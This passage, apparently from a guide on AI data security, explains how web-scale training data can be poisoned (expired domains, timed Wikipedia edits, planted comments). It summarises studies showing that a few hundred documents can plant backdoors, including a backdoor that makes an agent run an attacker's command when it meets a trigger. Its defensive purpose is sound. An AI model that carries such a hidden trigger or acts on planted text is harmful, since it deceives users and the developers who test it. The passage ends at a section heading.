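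The reviewers' screens don't show usernames, but some show a summary of the user's "memories", meaning what the person has used ChatGPT for before. The summary can include where they may live. It makes the writer easier to identify, as does a code that links one patient's messages. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

OpenAI replied that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss uncommon identifiers. Reviewers have instructions to escalate any personal information they come across, but by then they have already read it.

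Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalization may see some of it. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company that collects the data is responsible for telling users. At least in Europe, then, a company can't pass that duty on to a contractor. OpenAI's review was still running when the story came out, but users could now find out about it.

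### Which measures would have helped

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organizations that train or run AI systems. It recommends recording where data came from, encrypting it, restricting access according to its sensitivity, checking files for changes and deleting data securely. Most of this is standard practice in hospital IT departments. The guide adds that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. Under that rule, the hospital should guard the assistant's drafts and the model as carefully as the messages.

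| Measure | Mercor | Meta | ChatGPT review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep less, for less time | Yes: hackers can't copy identity papers that the company has deleted | Partly: fewer recorded screens would mean fewer exposed conversations | Partly: reviewers could rate many answers without the memory summary |
| Separate raw from cleaned data | Only if the two stores need different keys | Yes: staff could use cleaned recordings while the raw ones stayed closed | OpenAI already filters the chats, imperfectly |
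| Limit access, and test the limits | Partly: each stolen key would open less | Yes: this was the control that failed | No: OpenAI wanted the reviewers to have access |
| Log access | Afterwards, to establish what the intruder took | Afterwards, to establish whether anyone looked | Partly: logs can reveal a reviewer who browses |
| Set terms for suppliers | Yes for customers, if the work stays on their own platforms | No: Meta ran the program itself | Partly: terms can bind reviewers to secrecy |
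| Hash the dataset | No: the hackers copied data | No | No |

None of these measures would have spared ChatGPT users the surprise of learning that a person may read their conversations. OpenAI would have to tell them so plainly before they type. Encryption would probably have made little difference in any of the three cases. It protects the data on a stolen disk, but a database decrypts its records for any account with permission, including one that an intruder has taken over.

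To keep less data, the hospital should first set a deletion date for every copy. It can delete the contractor's export 30 days after accepting the edited files, because the clinic's own system still holds the originals. Litigants, as well as thieves, may want old data. OpenAI complained that the New York Times, which is suing it, had demanded 20 million stored ChatGPT conversations after first asking for 1.4 billion. But the hospital should keep the edited training files for as long as the model is in use, because it needs them to investigate a suspicious answer or find the messages of a patient who withdraws.

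The raw and edited messages belong in separate storage areas with separate accounts, because the people who run the training need only the edited set. Access should go to named people and expire when their task ends. The hospital should test these limits by logging in as an employee without permission and trying to open the files. At Meta, this test would have shown on Thursday that the fix had failed. Every read should leave an entry in a log that the readers can't edit. A contractor who spends two minutes on each message handles about 240 in an eight-hour day, so if an account opens 5,000 in an hour, someone is using it for something other than that work.

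If a key leaks, the hospital has to cancel it as well as delete the exposed copy. In May 2026 LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key, then took the file down but left the key working. In October an attacker used the key to distribute another malicious version of LiteLLM, which users downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The attacker was trying out stolen credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the package.

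The contractor's agreement should forbid any other use of the messages, including training other models, and require approval for subcontractors and proof of deletion. It also needs a deadline for reporting a breach. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April, but the notice with its findings is dated 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's last access. The GDPR generally gives an organization 72 hours to notify its regulator once it learns of a breach, so the hospital might require its contractor to report within one day. Because a contract can't keep an intruder out, the hospital gets more protection by having the contractor work on hospital computers with downloads switched off, so that the contractor never holds a copy.

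### How a hash reveals a change

All three events involved people reading data. The hospital also has to detect when people change it, and it can use hashes to do so. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no practical way to alter a file and keep its hash. Trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

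The hospital can fix a version of its dataset in four steps:

1. Hash each of the 50,000 edited records and list the results in a file, called a manifest.
2. Hash the manifest, which gives one short string for the whole dataset.
3. Store that string where nobody who can edit the records can change it.
4. Just before training, repeat the first two steps and compare the strings.

If the strings differ, someone has changed, added or removed something, and comparing the old manifest with the new one identifies the affected records. An attacker who could replace both the data and the stored string would go undetected, so the hospital should also sign each approved version, as the agencies recommend. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but others can verify.

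The same method works for software. A developer can list the hashes of approved libraries, and the installer rejects any version that doesn't match, such as one an attacker has just published. This could have stopped an automatic update to the malicious version of LiteLLM.

Hashes do not hide personal data. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possibilities, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match. The codes that link messages to patients should therefore be random, not hashes of phone numbers.

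Tampering by the contractor who prepares the files is harder to detect, because the contractor is supposed to edit the records and every edited record will have a new hash. The hospital can hash the export before handing it over, link each edited record to its original and compare the pairs. Since editing should mostly remove details, a program can list every reply that names a drug, clinic or pharmacy the original didn't mention. A few hundred replies altered to recommend one pharmacy would stand out on that list.

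The hospital has to make this comparison before it approves the dataset, because a hash proves only that the data has stayed the same since someone first hashed it. If a stranger rewrites a web page the day before a crawler copies it, the altered text will pass every later hash check.

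## Checking whether outsiders can plant text in the training data

Until someone hashes a web page, anyone who can write to it can change its text, and on much of the web that includes strangers. Site owners can publish whatever they like. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, many blogs and news sites publish readers' comments, and anyone who buys an expired domain controls what appears at existing links to it.

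To plant text in the training data, an attacker has to get it onto a page, keep it there until the crawler visits, and get it past the developer's cleaning software. A developer has to consider all these steps to know how exposed a corpus is. Most early research on data poisoning skipped them and assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset.

### Expired addresses and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to plant data that would have worked at the time. One uses datasets that consist of links. The publisher of LAION-400M, a collection of 408 million captioned images, released only the captions and web addresses, so users had to download the images from the original sites. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anybody can take over the domain and serve different images to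 everyone who downloads the dataset later. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. New datasets had the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its domains had already expired by the day of its release.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, answered every request for a picture with an error message and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them, and found only a speculator showing advertisements on a domain he had bought.

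An attacker could also plant text through Wikipedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when the snapshot software copies an article. The software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit shortly before the copy. Without changing any articles, Carlini and colleagues used the public record of past edits to estimate that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have reached a snapshot. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. An attacker would not reach these percentages in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, but an attack needs far fewer articles.

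Dataset publishers have fixed part of this. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, can check them. But of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably changed only because a site resized or recompressed them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

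For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and then applying corrections from trusted editors. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would let editors catch 90% of bad edits rather than 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they adopted either proposal.

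### How many planted comments survive

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Nearly everything else comes from ordinary web pages, and an attacker can't know in advance which of them a developer will use. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on such a page would end up in a corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

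P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The second and third each count only the pages that passed the previous step. Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the real comments with invented questions and answers, about 38 words long on average. They then extracted the text and ran the filters that the Olmo team used for Dolma 3. The table applies their results to a million pages.

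| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain passes about 0.13%. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) for that many to survive.

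The attack could take less or more effort than this number suggests. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. But many sites accept comments only from people with an account. Graf and colleagues separately examined 372,883 pages with comments and found that 84,429 of them (23%) had forms open to anyone. If those pages survive data cleaning as often as the rest, an attacker who used only open forms would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough.

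Quality filters do little against planted comments because they judge the page as a whole, so a short comment under a well-written article passes because of the article. Graf and colleagues found that pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, a difference they don't consider significant. When they had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds to get more of them past the filters, survival did not significantly improve.

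Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In the tests, random characters and repeated instructions survived this rewriting in about 1% of documents, and a backdoor's trigger survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems to protect better against backdoors than against propaganda.

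#### Why advertisements fail

Common Crawl is unlikely to capture text from advertisements, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites, which looks easier than posting comments. It saves a page as the server first sends it, without running the scripts that fill the advertising space when a reader opens the page in a browser. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Almost 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

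Some crawlers do run the scripts that load advertisements. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages this way, most advertising slots filled, but browsers keep most advertisements in separate frames that the surrounding page can't read. The little advertising text that appeared in the pages themselves came from Google's automatic suggestions or stray code, not from advertisers. The analysis left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

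#### What the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the people who run and read them. Their estimate therefore assumes that the comment is already on the saved page. On a live site, a spam filter might block the comment, or a moderator might delete it before the crawler arrives, so the estimate of 0.13% is probably too high for a random page.

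The estimate also covers only one open pipeline. Commercial labs may crawl different pages and don't publish their filters in full, so outsiders can't tell whether their figure is higher or lower. Developers who publish their filters let attackers pick pages that are likely to pass. Languages with little text on the web are more exposed, since the same number of comments makes up a larger share of their corpus.

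### Text from a search and text from training

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and a false page stops affecting the answers once the search no longer returns it. Text in the training data does change the parameters, and its effect can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. News reports often call both poisoned training data.

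Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. No developer collects new data, trains a model and releases it in a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. The headline *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words* also refers to research on the tools behind AI search. Companies plant text this way to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that sellers of peptides had spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to get into AI answers.

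In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary stating that President Trump had died of rabies. Members of a Reddit group had been posting the story as a joke. In *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, Gray (2026) identifies the group as r/poison, which started in January and has 46,000 followers, and writes that the language model "absorbed" the posts. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) gives the name as r/poisonai and treats the incident as a failure of AI search. The dates favor Dellinger's account. The posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and the false summary was in the news by 25 June. DuckDuckGo uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and those companies could hardly have trained new models on the posts and released them in under three weeks.

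A developer can check whether a model learned a false claim in training or found it through search by asking the same model the same question with search switched off. If the model still makes the claim, and the question didn't suggest it, the model probably learned it in training. A claim that first appeared after the developer finished collecting data can only have come from a search. If the training data is public, anyone can also look for the text in it.

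Text written for search engines can later enter a training corpus. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reports that Google announced it would train on Reddit posts. If a developer trains on users' conversations, a chatbot's answer that repeats a planted claim can also become training data.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that only copy posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder in July 2025, but the network kept publishing.

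Few people seem to read the network's sites. According to traffic data cited by The Decoder, one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in early 2025 that the network appeared intended to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

Another Russian operation stated this aim in internal documents. Bloomberg obtained 73 of them from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions, and InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes them. The agency planned imitation encyclopedias and about 200,000 web pages for Germany to influence both search engines and chatbots. It created at least three of the encyclopedias, which the hosting company later blocked.

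It is harder to tell whether such campaigns work. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's articles end up in the chatbots' training data. That may well be true, but testing the chatbots' answers can't show it, because they could have found the articles by searching the web.

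A second study found much less repetition. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, running the tests from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute these cases to data voids, topics that reliable outlets have hardly covered, so a search finds little except propaganda.

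The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about specific stories the network had spread, and an invented story may have few other sources until a fact-checker writes about it. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested topics, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from one sanctioned Russian group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or strengthened the claims, and 52% rebutted them.

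These studies are good evidence that propaganda can reach users through live search, especially on obscure topics, but none shows that it has changed a model's parameters. The network has 15 million articles on the open web, so developers' crawls have probably collected some of them. Companies with closed models could check by searching their own data for the network's web addresses.

### Sabotage as protest

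Some people openly try to damage AI models as a matter of principle. Poison Fountain gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. The project's members reportedly work for major US AI companies. Futurism quotes their view that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and their argument that regulation can't stop a technology already in use all over the world. Futurism questions how widely site owners will adopt the method and whether AI companies will simply filter the code out.

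Other activists have different reasons. According to *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026), the Reddit users behind the rabies story wanted to draw attention to problems with AI. Many artists and writers object that companies took their work without asking. Others hope people will stop using AI if it becomes unreliable enough.

A site owner may also feed a crawler useless text simply to defend the site. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a feature from the internet company Cloudflare that leads unauthorized crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages. The pages are realistic but irrelevant, and are meant to waste the crawler's resources. A developer can avoid this kind of junk by obeying the site's rules on crawling.

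One objection to sabotage is that it harms the wrong people, a risk that TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls "collateral damage". A false story about rabies does little harm, but a false drug dose could injure someone who had no part in building the model. Planted text can also mislead people who read the page directly. Among developers, sabotage may do the most damage to open projects, whose data sources and filters anyone can study, and to those working in smaller languages. Robbie Fordyce of Monash University told Gray that large companies may tolerate some poisoned text because they need human writing.

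Activists sometimes describe poisoning as civil disobedience. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that these systems are fairly easy to manipulate, but finds it hard to see poisoning as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text. Poison Fountain's supporters could answer that they want to weaken the models, not improve the web, but they have published no evidence that the poison survives data cleaning and affects a finished model.

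### What a developer can check

Developers can run the same test on any pipeline instead of relying on the figure of 0.13%, and Graf and colleagues have published their code. The developer puts harmless invented comments into saved copies of pages, runs the usual cleaning and counts how many comments remain. Repeating the test after each change to the filters shows whether the change helped.

**Provenance records.** For every document, the developer should record the web address, the crawl date, the dataset it came through, a hash of the saved page and whether strangers can add text to the page. If the dataset is a list of links without hashes, the developer can check whether a domain has changed owners since the publisher made the list. These records also let the developer remove a hostile network's pages as soon as somebody identifies it. CheckFirst, which tracks the Pravda sites, shares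 part of its data openly, and GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude.

Blocklists miss copies on other sites. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up from the wider web, so blocking 88 sites won't keep out everything they publish.

**Comparison of snapshots.** The developer compares the new copy of a page with one from an earlier crawl. Text that strangers have added since then can go through extra checks or wait until the next crawl, which gives moderators time to remove it. This would catch an edit made just before a snapshot, but not a comment that has stood unnoticed for a year or anything on a page that has no earlier copy. Pages also change for good reasons, so a difference should lead to a closer look rather than automatic deletion.

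Graf and colleagues recommend extracting text with software that recognizes comment sections, so that developers can delete them or filter them separately from the article. A comment then can't pass the quality filter because of the article above it. If the software removed 95% of planted comments, the chance of one entering the training data would fall from 0.13% to under 0.007%, and an attacker would need about 3.7 million attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 documents in.

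Deleting all comments would also remove conversations that developers want, and forums consist mostly of comments. A developer could keep comments from sites that require accounts and have active moderators. Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. These are the company's own figures and don't measure how much Reddit misses, so developers still need a separate filter for forum text.

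Only the base model's publisher can run these checks on the web data behind it, unless the publisher has released that data, so the hospital should ask which checks were run. The hospital can run them on anything it adds itself. If it wants to include public leaflets about medicines, it can take them from a few known institutions, leave out any comments and compare copies made some months apart. If the assistant also searches the web while drafting a reply, the hospital needs to limit which sites the assistant can use, because a false page about lithium could reach Marta Keller without having been in the training data.

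## How much poisoned data an attack needs

The estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 web pages depends on one experiment, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Before it, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safe, because 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is ten billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 novels. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus doesn't protect the model, and it gives the attacker more pages to poison.

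### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a model whose developers found that this ratio makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. In each case, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

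The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Few attackers would want this, but researchers can measure it before post-training, when a model can't yet follow instructions or refuse them. They used perplexity, which comes from the loss described earlier:

perplexity = 2^(average loss per token, in bits)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably worse at that point.

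With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

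More clean text might weaken the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. These effects could have cancelled out in this comparison because model size and clean data grew together. The extra runs on half and double the data help to separate them, since the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed fixed. In those runs, attack success still depended on the number of poisoned documents.

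A different backdoor gave the same result. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on millions of clean documents does little to change what the model predicts after the trigger.

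#### Why the spacing of poisoned documents can matter

The attack's success also depended on how the poisoned documents were spread across training batches. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of sequential gradient steps (the adjustments after each batch) on poisoned data. Putting fifty poisoned documents in one batch instead of fifty separate batches reduces the number of these steps from fifty to one.

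This is still a hypothesis, but the effect appeared only when poison filled a large part of a batch. An outsider whose text is scattered across a web crawl would rarely get two documents into the same batch, so the number of poisoned documents would nearly equal the number of training steps that include one.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior and one kind of document, and the experiment shows only that the threshold was between 100 and 250. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

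### Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset

An attacker who can alter fine-tuning data may need fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset.

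Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. In the formula for Llama, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed by only three or four. They warn against using the formula to predict what happens with much larger datasets, because other formulas could fit the same results.

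With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language-switching backdoor to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, made a larger difference than dataset size. The attack needed about 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and about 90 at the lowest.

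Ninety examples would be 0.18% of the hospital's 50,000 messages. The contractor who prepares the files could alter that many replies in an afternoon, and the tens of thousands of unaltered ones might not cancel their effect. A backdoor that recommends a pharmacy could require a different number. The hospital's threat model should state how many replies a person could change, rather than only a percentage, because "less than 1% of the data" sounds safe but could mean almost 500 replies.

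#### Poisoned reasoning with correct answers

Developers teach models to reason by training them on examples that contain a question, pages of written working and a final answer. Many download these datasets from public sites, where the most popular have tens of thousands of downloads a month. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the working and left the questions and correct answers unchanged.

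In one study's main experiment, researchers poisoned 10 chemistry problems in a dataset of 1,000 examples by adding references to an invented textbook to the reasoning. They then fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on the dataset and asked it to recommend study materials for organic chemistry, a kind of question that was not in the training data. The model recommended the invented book in 79% of its answers, and never did so when asked about other subjects.

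Poisoned examples about one subject could also change the model's behavior on an unrelated one. Chemistry problems with altered reasoning led the model to promote a particular privacy product in 69% of its answers about online privacy. In a test with programming data, poisoning 200 of 20,000 examples made the model use the wrong software library in 98% of relevant programs. An attacker could publish malicious code under that library's name.

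False ideas were harder to plant than advertisements. The model repeated a mistaken chemistry definition in 43% of answers and repeated exaggerated claims about online anonymity in 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that the false ideas competed with correct information from pretraining.

The ten examples aren't directly comparable to the 50 to 90 in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment. Training went through the dataset three times, so it used poisoned examples 30 times, and each one could contain thousands of tokens. Chaudhari and colleagues also kept the dataset the same size as they added poisoned examples, so both the number and the share rose. Their results show that a few examples can be enough, but not whether ten would still work in a dataset of a million.

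A developer who judged the dataset by its effect on test scores would probably keep it. In the privacy advertising test, the fine-tuned model scored about 10 to 13 percentage points higher than the original on three mathematics and science tests. This improvement came from learning to reason, and the poison didn't prevent it.

### Whether later training removes the poison

An attacker who poisons web text needs the effect to survive post-training. Souly and colleagues tested what happens when a poisoned model continues to train on clean data, but they did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training.

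In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. How fast it faded depended on how the poison was inserted, although too few cases were tested to find a rule. In one run the backdoor also became more precise, which makes it harder to find by accident. At first the model sometimes reacted to strings that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon corrected most of these mistakes while the real trigger still worked fairly often.

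Clean fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training against the unwanted behavior took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, and 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, even though none contained the trigger. Similar training brought the attack success rate in Pythia close to zero. The researchers knew that the backdoor made the models answer in German, but a real developer may not know which behavior to train against.

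#### An agent that runs an attacker's command

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous backdoor through every stage of training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent wrote a command that would download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

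They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to add anything after training. The table gives attack success after all post-training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

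| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Hu and colleagues use 32 attempts because an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor is for a single request. With the file path trigger, the largest model wrote the malicious command about half the time.

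Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never wrote the command in response to a standard set of harmless requests, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-string tests. Models trained without poison never wrote it. The poisoned agents were also about as capable as the clean ones.

The wording of the poison made a large difference. Some documents showed the behavior in imitation conversations between a user and an assistant, while others were ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With the file path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command within 32 attempts in 92.7% of tests after training on the technical documents, but in only 3.2% after training on the imitation conversations.

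#### Why 0.1% is a great deal of text

Hu and colleagues give document counts only for their lower poison rates. At 0.01% they used 50,000 documents, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. If each planted document had a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus, as estimated earlier, the attacker would need to plant nearly 400 million to get that many in.

Hu and colleagues also tried far less poison. In one run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command within 32 attempts in 1.4% of tests. This run used the rare string, so its result should be compared with the 20.0% for that string at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, not the 92.7% for file paths. With 50,000 documents the success rate was only 0.8%, lower than with 2,500, which they attribute to random variation between runs.

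Every run with 250 documents gave 0.0%. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, because the task was harder and the documents were shorter. A poisoned document had about 200 tokens here, compared with 1,680 in the work by Souly and colleagues. The 2,500 short documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 long ones. Comparisons between poisoning experiments need to account for document length as well as number.

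The low-dose runs don't show a constant threshold either. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The smaller models were also trained on a smaller amount of clean text in these runs. Each model was run only once, so random variation could explain much of the difference. Nobody yet knows how many documents an attacker needs for this backdoor.

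#### A planted brand preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments survive data cleaning, also tested how such comments affect a model. They wrote questions and answers that favored one company over a competitor and added them to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model should score about 50%.

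With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the base models preferred the promoted company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. Much of this difference disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
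| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Each pair of companies had only 20 test statements, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. The general trend is clear, however. Larger models kept less of the planted preference, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more likely to keep the backdoor.

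Before fine-tuning, the preference shifts that Graf and colleagues measured tracked the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share of the training data. Their models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poison rate a larger model trained on more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in poison rate. The study did not hold the count fixed, so this is only a comparison across its published results, but it suggests that the amount of poison can matter more than its share even without a trigger.

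### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

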